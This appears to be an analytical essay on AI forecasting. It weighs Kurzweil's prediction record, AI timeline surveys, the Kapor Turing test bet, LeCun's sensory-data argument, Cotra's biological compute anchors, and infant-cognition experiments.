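Kurzweil marks his prediction "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct. He counts MP3 players, cameras, phones and tablets as portable computers, and most of those had no keyboard in 2009. Anyone who takes "portable computer" to mean a laptop will mark it false. Kurzweil points out that the full passage describes devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions. That supports counting smartphones, but MP3 players and cameras seem not to fit the description, and he needs many small devices to reach "most".

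Kurzweil also predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. By his own account, nobody could buy one as of June 2009. By December several phones had translation apps, and one app later reached the top of the iPhone chart in Japan. So the technology arrived on time, but it is doubtful that people "commonly used" it. Kurzweil argues that "commonly" doesn't mean everywhere. Armstrong told his volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by such words, and to give no benefit of the doubt.

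Numerical predictions leave less room for argument. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations per second, by 2009. When he graded his own predictions in late 2010, the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine for 2012. The prediction fails even with the two extra years Armstrong allows. Kurzweil said it was off by a few years, while one critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong". An eightfold shortfall is three doublings, which take about three years at Kurzweil's rate of progress, so his description is more accurate than the critic's.

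The score also depends on how the text is divided into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. In Armstrong's list, these are two separate statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50% for the passage even though its only surprising claim was wrong.

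Kurzweil's later predictions are just as open to interpretation. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* quotes him telling an audience in 2005, "By 2010 computers will disappear." He meant that tiny computers would be embedded in clothes and surroundings. He can claim to have been right in that sense, although a listener might reasonably have expected something else.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. He thought even 30% correct was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were so specific. But there is no obvious way to work out what score to expect by chance, as several readers told him, and no other forecaster was scored on the same questions. In 2020, one of those readers noticed that Kurzweil had tended to expect too much change in hardware and biology, such as chips made of carbon nanotubes, and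 had done better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. This pattern matters more for his 2029 prediction than his overall score does. If the reader is right, Kurzweil's best predictions were about software, the part of the problem that his price curves don't cover.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Kurzweil's smaller predictions are only indirect evidence about AGI. Other people's predicted dates for AGI are a more direct comparison. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 included a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

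The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). The two groups' predictions looked almost identical when plotted, and so did the 15 predictions whose date had already passed without human-level AI.

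One explanation is that 20 years is a convenient prediction, near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also suggested, less cynically, that people become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, which nobody predicting human-level AI ever has. This would make experts no better than anyone else at choosing a date, however much they know about AI.

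Still, two-thirds of the experts chose some other interval, and Armstrong and Sotala call the pattern weak evidence. The database also mixes definitions, because Armstrong did not adjust the dates of predictions about machines slightly below human level or far above it. Kurzweil's 1999 prediction was 30 years ahead, outside the popular range, and his 2005 prediction was 24 years ahead, inside it. He has kept his date at 2029, unlike the people in the old joke that AI is always 20 years away.

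The study also tested a common accusation against Kurzweil, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. They rejected the law because only 12 of those predictions (22%) placed AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

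That result refutes the strict version, in which the date falls near the end of the predictor's life. But someone who hopes technology will save them from death should be equally happy with a much earlier date, and the count of 12 doesn't test that looser version. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He does hope that technology will save him from dying of old age, but that hope is poor evidence that his dates are wrong.

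The study's most useful idea for the dispute about learning from the senses is its distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that can be finished with enough money and effort, and people can often predict how long it will take. Insight is an idea nobody has had yet. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture, even though they know exactly what needs proving. Armstrong and Sotala accept forecasts based on computing power only from people who have shown that AI needs no new insight, and they found that many forecasters skip that step.

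### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They set the stakes at $20,000 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*), which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor argued that a computer would not understand subtle human experiences and emotions, and that a judge would notice.

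*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, for two hours per candidate. One candidate is a computer and the other three are people whom the judges don't know. All of them may invent a life history. Afterwards each judge decides whether each candidate is human, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer must do two things to pass:

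- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human
- get a median rank at least as high as those of two of the three people

Suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 3, so its median rank is 3. If the three people have median ranks of 4, 2 and 1, the computer has matched or beaten two of them and meets the second condition. This condition is quite demanding, because even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would in effect be ranked at random and could fail through bad luck.

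A full session must contain at least three such trials, but the rules set no number that the computer has to pass. A committee will settle the details, with one member from each side and a third whom the two choose together. Kurzweil can call for a test before 2029 if he finds the money for it.

The bet was still open in late 2025. Barnett (2020) had posted it as a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. In November 2025, two play-money markets on Manifold that used the same rules, listed on the page *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at only 52% and 55%.

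### Five minutes and two hours

By then a computer had already passed an easier version. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each participant chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. They picked the two baseline systems, ELIZA (a simple chatbot from the 1960s) and GPT-4o, 23% and 21% of the time.

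The same researchers had run a weaker test the year before, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). Each participant had only one partner, either a person or a machine. Participants took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. In the later experiment, they took GPT-4.5 for human more often than they did the people it was competing with.

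| | Kapor bet | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both at once |
| People to compare with | Three | One |
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Participants from two separate populations |
| Judge's task | Call each candidate human or machine, then rank all four | Say which of the two is human |

If GPT-4.5 had a 73% chance of fooling each of the bet's judges, it would fool at least two of the three about 82% of the time. But a judge with two hours has at least 24 times as long to probe. A system could forget what it said an hour earlier, or slip on a question that never comes up in small talk. When Jones and Bergen analyzed the 2024 test, they found that style and social and emotional manner mattered more than traditional intelligence. A five-minute chat is therefore only weak evidence of how a system would do in the bet,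 and weaker evidence of whether it is an AGI.

In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Kurzweil could have claimed an early success for his prediction, but he was unimpressed and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He correctly expected a long run of dubious claims. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds people still divided over whether language models have passed and whether passing would show that they think.

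### The sceptics' record

Predictions of slow progress have also been wrong, most famously about Go. In July 1997, shortly after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. At the time, he said, a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

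Hut's reasoning resembles the argument from child learning, in that both conclude machines must be very far from a skill because people pick it up quickly and machines can't do it at all. The gap between people and machines at Go was real, but it was a poor guide to how long the gap would last. Go is also a much easier setting than a kitchen, since the rules are fixed and a program can play itself millions of times. The example is therefore a good reason to distrust a prediction of "a hundred years", but a weaker reason to expect machines to learn from the senses soon.

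Some doubters have had to correct themselves within a few years. Two people bet that AI would pass no more than one of a set of milestones by the end of 2025. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them wrote that he expected to lose. He said his timelines had been "simply too long" and that he had not noticed that past trends already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed down a lot. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast that underestimated language models on a word puzzle. It also includes an optimist's forecast of when a model of a given quality would fit on modest hardware, which was wrong by a quarter of a year.

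Other sceptics' predictions are hard to check because they gave no date. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* after reading Kurzweil's 2005 book. He accepted that superintelligent machines might exist a century later but thought this less likely than many technically minded people did. That is a reasonable opinion, but only the arrival of such machines could show it to be wrong in the next few decades.

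Rodney Brooks has been much more careful, and his dated predictions run to 2050. Like Kurzweil, he scores his own predictions, beginning with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (2019). Many of them say that something will happen "not before" a certain year, so they are correct unless it happens sooner. Dan Luu, a programmer who has reviewed the records of futurists, gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, which he attributes to Caplan making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made bad ones. A cautious forecaster can score highly this way and still miss the few changes that matter most.

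Gary Marcus's bet will be easier to judge because he and his opponent agreed on a list of tasks for AI to manage by the end of 2027, a panel of judges, and a rough limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

In RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), Kurzweil recalls that his 1999 prediction alarmed people so much that Stanford held a conference of a thousand people to discuss it. He says they agreed that human-level AI would come, but thought it would take a hundred years. This is his own account, given more than 25 years later. Even if he remembers it accurately, their estimate runs to 2099, so it hasn't been proved wrong yet.

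### From small predictions to one date

Most of the predictions that volunteers could grade were about products, such as lighter computers or phones that translate. In 1999 engineers already had crude versions of many of these, and the main uncertainty was when they would be good and cheap enough to sell. A price curve helps predict that, but it is much less help in finding a new way for machines to learn.

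The predictions are also not all independent. If chips improve on schedule, dozens of statements about small, fast or cheap computers come true together. One of Armstrong's readers gave the extreme example of somebody predicting computer performance for each of a thousand consecutive minutes. Those predictions would almost certainly all succeed or all fail, so we would learn about as much from them as from a single prediction.

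Kurzweil's record is a reason to allow for delay, but we can't tell from it how much. If he is right about what will happen but ten years early, his date of 2029 becomes 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the 30 years from 1999 become 60, and the date becomes 2059. Neither correction fits all his past predictions. Translation apps arrived within the year he named, the 20-petaflop computer was about three years late, and three-dimensional phone calls were not close to arriving when their date came.

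People will also disagree about how to score Kurzweil's AGI prediction. "AGI" is at least as loose a term as "portable computer" or "commonly used", and Kurzweil has already argued that he would be essentially correct if the machine arrived in 2033.

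## How much data and computation learning from the senses would take

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on a count of calculations, but LeCun's best-known argument compares amounts of data. By the age of four, he says, a child has taken in about as much data through its eyes as the largest language models get from text, so nobody should expect text alone to produce human-level intelligence. His arithmetic is right to within a factor of about ten, but the number of bytes people take in is a poor measure of what they learn. Learning from the senses looks like it would take either little computation or an unattainable amount, depending on whether engineers have to repeat the work evolution has already done.

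### A four-year-old's bytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte per second, the two eyes deliver 2 megabytes per second, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes over four years.

LeCun has used different rates for the optic nerve. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces his highest estimate, which assumes 10 bytes per second on each fibre, or 20 megabytes per second and about 10¹⁵ bytes in total. LeCun compared this with a language model trained on 10¹³ tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) at 2 bytes each, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data. In a talk quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he put the optic nerve's rate at about 1 megabyte per second and the text at 10¹⁴ bytes, and treated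 the two totals as equal.

| Assumed rate of vision | Child's total by age four | Text | Child ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes per second | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 58 |
| 2 megabytes per second | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.2 |
| 1 megabyte per second | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.6 |

Despite its headline, The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that at a 2026 summit in Paris he put all the text on the internet and the child's vision at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. The earlier factor of 50 disappeared because he cut his estimate of the rate of vision tenfold and raised his estimate of the size of the text fivefold. Part of the increase for text may come from a different way of counting bytes, since a computer needs roughly two bytes to store a token's number, while the letters of a typical English token take up four or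 five.

Physiologists' figures support both LeCun's low rates and his high one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate of 10⁷ bits (1.25 megabytes) per second for one retina. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) put the capacity of one optic nerve at 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second or less. They assume that a strong stimulus makes every fibre fire 50 times a second and that each firing carries 2 bits. LeCun's low rates are therefore close to a retina's ordinary output, and his high rate is close to the nerve's limit.

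The retina, though, compresses visual signals at least tenfold before they reach the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the eye's colour-sensitive cells at 1.6 gigabits per second per eye. Counting at those cells would give the four-year-old about 2 × 10¹⁶ bytes, 200 times the text, and LeCun's argument gives no reason to prefer counting at either the cells or the optic nerve.

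### Redundant video and blind children

During the two seconds that the ball from the earlier example is behind its screen, the child's brain receives about 4 megabytes of data at LeCun's middle rate. Nearly all of this data is repeated information about the screen and the floor.

LeCun agrees that video is redundant but considers this an advantage. In self-supervised learning, a network learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its input, which only works if the parts depend on one another. A network could learn nothing from random static, however many bytes it received. He is right, but redundancy also makes the byte count a weaker measure of how much there is to learn. Once a learner has grasped a pattern, more examples of it add very little, and a small child spends a lot of time looking at the same things.

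Text is redundant too. Zheng and Meister use the standard estimate that a letter of English carries about 1 bit of information, although computers usually store it in 8. Video can be compressed much further than text, depending on which details one is willing to lose.

Blind children are a more serious problem for the argument, because they grow up with normal intelligence. A reader's comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* proposes including blind and deafblind people whenever language models and people are compared by sensory data. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* collects figures of 10⁶ bits per second for touch and 10⁵ for hearing. At those rates, a blind four-year-old has received about 8 × 10¹² bytes, roughly a twelfth of the text in LeCun's comparison. By his measure, the language model has richer experience than the blind child, even though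 the child knows that a dropped bottle falls.

So the sheer quantity of visual data can't explain human intelligence. Blind children still touch things, move around and listen, which means that they are no evidence that a mind can do without the senses altogether. What they suggest is that a fairly narrow channel is enough, if the learner can act on the world and get an answer back. (The same comment also points out that leading models train on images as well as text, so LeCun's figure for the machine is incomplete.)

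### How much people retain

Another approach is to estimate how much information a person retains. The obvious method is to count synapses, the connections between neurons. Zheng and Meister multiply 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each and get about 50 terabytes. This is an upper limit on storage, and Merkle objects in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that nobody knows how many synapses contribute to memory.

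Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated the size of human memory from people's performance instead. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe two of his methods. In one, he calculated that a memory would need 10 to 14 bits per picture to match people's accuracy at recognising pictures they had seen before. In the other, he estimated how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each. His estimates were all around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, for an adult's whole memory. Other researchers have criticised the methods in detail, and Landauer has replied.

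Zheng and Meister reach a similar order of magnitude from the speed of human behaviour. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. At about 1 bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studies the cube for about 5.5 seconds and takes in 65 bits, enough to identify one arrangement among 4 × 10¹⁹. That is about 12 bits per second. Their other examples range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a person who learned without sleeping for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours would yield 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes.

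*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes this rate as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. Two critics, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, accept something like this limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Their objection matters here because a toddler learning to walk or catch a ball is learning that kind of control.

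Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds little information, at least in vision. Researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the visual areas of the kittens' brains partly rewired to match. A kitten normally sees edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a 40-degree range. Even if they learned the new range perfectly, they gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

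That calculation measures how much the kittens learned, but not how much they had to see to learn it. A learner may need a huge amount of evidence to settle on a very short answer, and Kurzweil's argument from the small genome has much the same problem. The memory estimates are good evidence that a child stores far less than 10¹⁴ bytes. But they don't show that a machine could learn a world model from 100 megabytes of video, because nobody knows how to pick the right 100 megabytes beforehand.

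### A child's words and a model's

The machine has far more data than the child if the comparison is in words instead of bytes. Frank (2023) gives a million words a month as a rough upper limit on what a child hears. The totals in the table can be calculated from that rate, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 60 million words |
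| Twenty-year-old | 200 million words |
| BabyLM, smaller budget | 10 million words |
| BabyLM, larger budget | 100 million words |
| Chinchilla, a 2022 language model | 10¹² tokens |
| Large model in LeCun's "50 times" version | 10¹³ tokens |

At three-quarters of a word per token, LeCun's large model has read about 125,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

BabyLM is a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives its two usual word limits, which a child would reach at Frank's rate in ten months and a little over eight years. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), ordinary large models need a thousand to ten thousand times more words than children do, and still do worse than people on many tests.

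But the competition's winning entries used a better network design to outperform models trained on trillions of words. Other teams did well by training on shorter passages or by having a small network imitate an already trained one. So some of the gap between children and machines came from wasteful methods, which researchers could improve once they had a reason to train on fewer words.

The rest of the gap may be harder to close. The competition gives grammar a lot of weight, but Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that sentence structure accounts for only about 700 of the roughly 12.5 million bits an adult has learned about English. About 12 million of those bits are word meanings, a figure that assumes 40,000 words and 300 yes-or-no distinctions for each.

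Meaning is also where experience of the world should help most. A child who has dropped many cups needs very few sentences to learn the word "fall". Such experience would explain part of the child's advantage, which fits LeCun's view. But a better learning rule or some inborn knowledge would explain it as well, and the word counts don't distinguish between the three explanations.

### Five hundred lifetimes of computation

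If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as Carlsmith estimates, it performs 10²⁴ FLOP over 10⁹ seconds of life, or about 32 years.

AI companies passed that total some time ago. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the total, and the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times. But children learn how balls behave long before they are 32. By age four, a child's brain has performed only about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, including during sleep, and Grok 4's training used about 4,000 times that.

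Even if the brain ran at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a hundred times Carlsmith's figure, Grok 4's training would still exceed a lifetime's computation. It would fall short only if the brain ran faster than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The bigger unknown is how efficiently the software uses the computation, the issue Yudkowsky raised in his objection to Kurzweil.

AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, used computation much less efficiently than a child does. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, close to what a four-year-old's brain has performed. With that computation, AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes and learned only one game.

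The figures for AlphaStar come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the fullest attempt to use facts about biology to estimate what advanced AI would require. Ajeya Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy about transformative AI, which she expected to raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. That is a different test from matching a person at every task, though a system that passed one might well pass the other.

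Cotra's "lifetime anchor" starts from the same 10²⁴ FLOP, which she raises about a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, a step she calls somewhat arbitrary. One of her reasons is that the AI systems of 2020 needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. Another is that human-made devices tend to cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Babies may also be born with knowledge, of faces or solid objects for instance, that a machine would need extra training to acquire.

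She didn't trust this anchor much. She argued that if 10²⁷ FLOP were enough, a rich company could already have afforded the training, and one would have done it. Companies have since used about half that much computation in a single training run. People still dispute whether the resulting language models are AGI. The lifetime anchor remains untested for learning from the senses, because no company spent that money teaching a machine to see the world as an infant does.

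### The price of evolution's search

The "evolution anchor" is Cotra's estimate of the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons:

1. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. For most of that time the typical animal with neurons was tiny. Cotra assumes 10²¹ of them alive at any moment, each with a nervous system like a small worm's, performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second.
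3. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second.
4. Over the whole period that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times the computation of one lifetime. A factor of 10⁷ comes from the longer period and a factor of 10¹⁰ from adding up all the animals. The gap is so wide because the evolution anchor includes the computation needed to find a working brain by trial and error, starting from almost nothing. A baby is born with a brain whose layout, learning rules and inborn tendencies already work, and the lifetime anchor covers only what that brain does afterward.

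Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between. These assume a network of about the brain's size, trained with the methods of 2020. The computation needed then depends on how long the learner has to wait to find out how well it did, which she calls the horizon. The horizon for the ball behind the screen is two seconds, so learning everyday physics should be near the low end of the range, while learning to run a company would be near the high end. She also considered a "genome anchor", a network as fast as a brain but with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. She doubted that anybody could design one soon.

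The last column below shows how long it would take for the required computation to cost no more than Grok 4's training run did, if the price of computation halved every year.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4's training | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, unadjusted | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | 0 |
| One lifetime, with Cotra's adjustment | 10²⁷ | 2 times | 1 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20,000 times | 14 |
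| Genome-sized design | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million times | 23 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 2 × 10¹¹ times | 38 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ times | 48 |

The lower rows give a calculation behind the phrase "decades away". If prices halved every eighteen months, which is closer to the recent trend, the 48 years would become 71. But the years are too high in one respect, because Cotra's estimates are for the algorithms of 2020. In its summary of her method, the research group Epoch AI lists better algorithms and larger budgets alongside cheaper hardware, and since 2020 algorithms have improved and budgets have grown a great deal.

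Even the 10⁴¹ figure could be too high or too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counts the animals' neurons but leaves out their environment. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating food, weather and predators, which might take many orders of magnitude more computation. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* instead estimates how much energy animals had available for computing, and gets upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. This is a useful check on her number for the animals, but it doesn't answer Sempere's objection, because the energy available to animals doesn't include the energy that drives the weather.

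There are also good reasons to expect engineers to need much less. Evolution's only signal was which animals survived and bred, which is slow and noisy, and Cotra mentions smaller populations and clearer signals as easy improvements. Engineers can also study what evolution produced. AI researchers already have some ideas, so the evolution anchor is better read as the computation it would take to find a method without any.

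### Data, computation or method

Raw footage is plentiful. LeCun has pointed out that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube about every half hour, though most of it is edited and none of it responds to the viewer. That is ample data if watching is enough, but if a learner has to handle objects and feel their resistance, as the example of blind children rather suggests, the useful data barely exists yet and somebody will have to collect it with robots. Even plain recordings of what a child sees are scarce. Researchers who train networks on them have had only hundreds of hours, a few per cent of a four-year-old's experience.

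Computation is probably not the main shortage either, provided that the lifetime anchor is the right one. Whether it is depends much more on what babies are born with than on the brain's exact speed. If what they are born with is simple enough for engineers to copy or replace, the amount of computation a child uses is already affordable. If it is so intricate that only something like evolution's search could find it, no computer planned today would come close to running that search.

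That leaves the method, which LeCun himself considers the problem. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he recalls working on video prediction for at least ten years and being surprised when the same idea succeeded first with text. Self-supervised learning from video proved "much harder". A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there is a fixed list of them. There is no such list for images, since even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. He calls the remaining problem a scientific question and denies that more scale or engineering will solve it.

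His byte count therefore supports his case less than he suggests. It shows that a child has plenty of sensory data, but machines have plenty too, and they still can't do what the child does with it. No present system learns as much from 16,000 hours of experience as a four-year-old does, and that is better evidence that a method is missing.

But a machine might not need to be that efficient. AlphaStar learned more slowly than a person but became very good at StarCraft because its makers could give it thousands of lifetimes of play. The largest training runs so far have used mostly text, so nobody knows what today's video methods would learn from thousands of childhoods' worth of video and as much computation as Grok 4's training used, or whether that would be enough.

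## What infants are born with and what they learn

LeCun thinks babies are born knowing little and learn how objects behave by watching them. Psychologists have tested this idea for about forty years and still disagree. Babies a few months old seem to expect hidden objects to stay where they are, and newly hatched chicks behave the same way before they have seen anything hidden. If animals start life with this much structure, the makers of AGI need to find a suitable starting structure for their systems and don't have to imitate a blank slate.

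### Measuring what a baby expects

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget hid toys under cloths and found that babies younger than about nine months did not lift the cloth to get them back. He concluded that, for a young baby, an object out of sight no longer exists. Other psychologists suspected that the babies knew where the toy was but could not yet combine two actions, lifting and then grasping. To find out, they needed a test that didn't involve reaching.

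The violation-of-expectation method uses looking time instead. A typical experiment begins with habituation, in which a baby watches one event repeatedly until it loses interest, usually defined as looking for half as long as at the start. The baby then sees a possible event and an impossible one, made as similar as the experimenters can make them, while an observer who can't see the events times how long the baby looks. If babies look longer at the impossible event, and control experiments rule out more mundane explanations, researchers infer that the babies expected something else to happen.

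*Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983) used an earlier version with no impossible event. The experimenters showed 32 four-month-olds a rod with a block in front of its middle. The two visible ends moved from side to side together for half the babies, while only the top end moved for the others. Once the babies had habituated, the experimenters removed the block and showed each baby a complete rod and a rod with a gap in the middle.

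Babies who had seen the ends move together looked at the complete rod only 0.6 seconds longer than at the last habituation display. They looked at the broken rod 32.2 seconds longer, as though it was new and they had seen a single rod all along. The comparison group looked about 8 seconds longer at each. Most of the difference came from the first time the babies saw each rod.

When the rod stood still, other four-month-olds showed no preference, even though its ends matched in colour and lined up. The babies apparently used shared movement, not appearance, to decide what belonged together. Kellman and Spelke suggested that this might reflect an inborn conception of an object.

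### The drawbridge

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) tested 21 babies, aged five months and twelve days on average, with a possible and an impossible event. The babies first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they habituated to it. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it after turning 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen turned the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone, then swung back to reveal the box unharmed.

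The babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already grown bored with the full swing. In a control experiment with the box beside the screen, 22 other babies showed no overall preference. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated the test with younger babies. The table gives their average looking times in seconds.

| Age and speed of habituation | Full swing, box in the way (impossible) | Short swing, box in the way (possible) | Full swing, no box | Short swing, no box |
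|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months | 29.2 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, fast | 23.8 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| 3½ months, slow | 23.5 | 27.7 | 20.3 | 18.3 |

As a group, the youngest babies showed no effect. Baillargeon split them into fast and slow habituators after looking at the results. That split alone would be weak evidence, but she found the same pattern in 24 more babies, using a Mr Potato Head toy instead of the box.

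*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes another experiment that is harder to explain by a liking for certain movements. A tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half but never appeared in the window. Babies of five and a half months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. But if they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, they looked equally long at both events, apparently because they had worked out that the trick used two rabbits.

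### Core knowledge

Spelke, now at Harvard, developed these findings into the theory of core knowledge. She argues that babies are born with a few specialised systems for thinking about objects, places, numbers and other people. The object system assumes that objects hold together, move along unbroken paths and affect one another only by contact. Perez and Feigenson (2022) list similar evidence from other domains. For example, babies look longer when five objects added to five more seem to make five instead of ten.

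Core knowledge includes much less than an adult knows about physics. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) found that four-month-olds used the continuity of an object's path to judge whether they had seen one object or two. But whether the time an object spent behind a wide screen matched its speed had no detectable effect on their judgment. So when the ball from the earlier example rolls behind its screen, a four-month-old may expect it to keep existing without expecting it to take two seconds to come out.

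Babies also refine what they expect about gravity. At about three months, they seem to expect a box to stay up if it touches a platform at all. By about six and a half months, they take account of how much of the box rests on the platform. LeCun often shows audiences a timetable of such abilities, compiled by the psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux, as evidence that babies learn by observation. But an ability that appears at six months could come from learning or from the brain's continued growth. Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can usually learn little about where an expectation came from by finding it at a given age.

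### Separating birth from experience

Newborns have had almost no visual experience, so they make a better test. Slater et al. (1996) showed them the moving rod and found that they responded as though it were two pieces. That suggests babies learn to see it as one object, or that the necessary part of the brain matures during the first months. But newborns also see poorly. In a 2006 experiment, Eloisa Valenza and her colleagues in Padua replaced the smooth motion with a flickering one, and newborns then seemed to see a single rod.

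Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has raised chicks in a world where nothing is ever hidden, which nobody can do with a baby. The chicks live from hatching in boxes with display screens for walls, so the experimenters control nearly everything the chicks see. A chick becomes attached to the first object it sees and tries to stay near it, so the experimenters can test it without training it. In a 2024 paper written with Spelke and others, Wood reported that chicks that had never seen one object hide another still looked for their object where it had disappeared.

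Wood's team raised other chicks in a world where the object moved instantly to another hiding place whenever it went out of sight. After thousands of these events and no normal ones, the chicks still searched as though hidden objects stay put. A blank-slate learner should have learned to expect the object to move.

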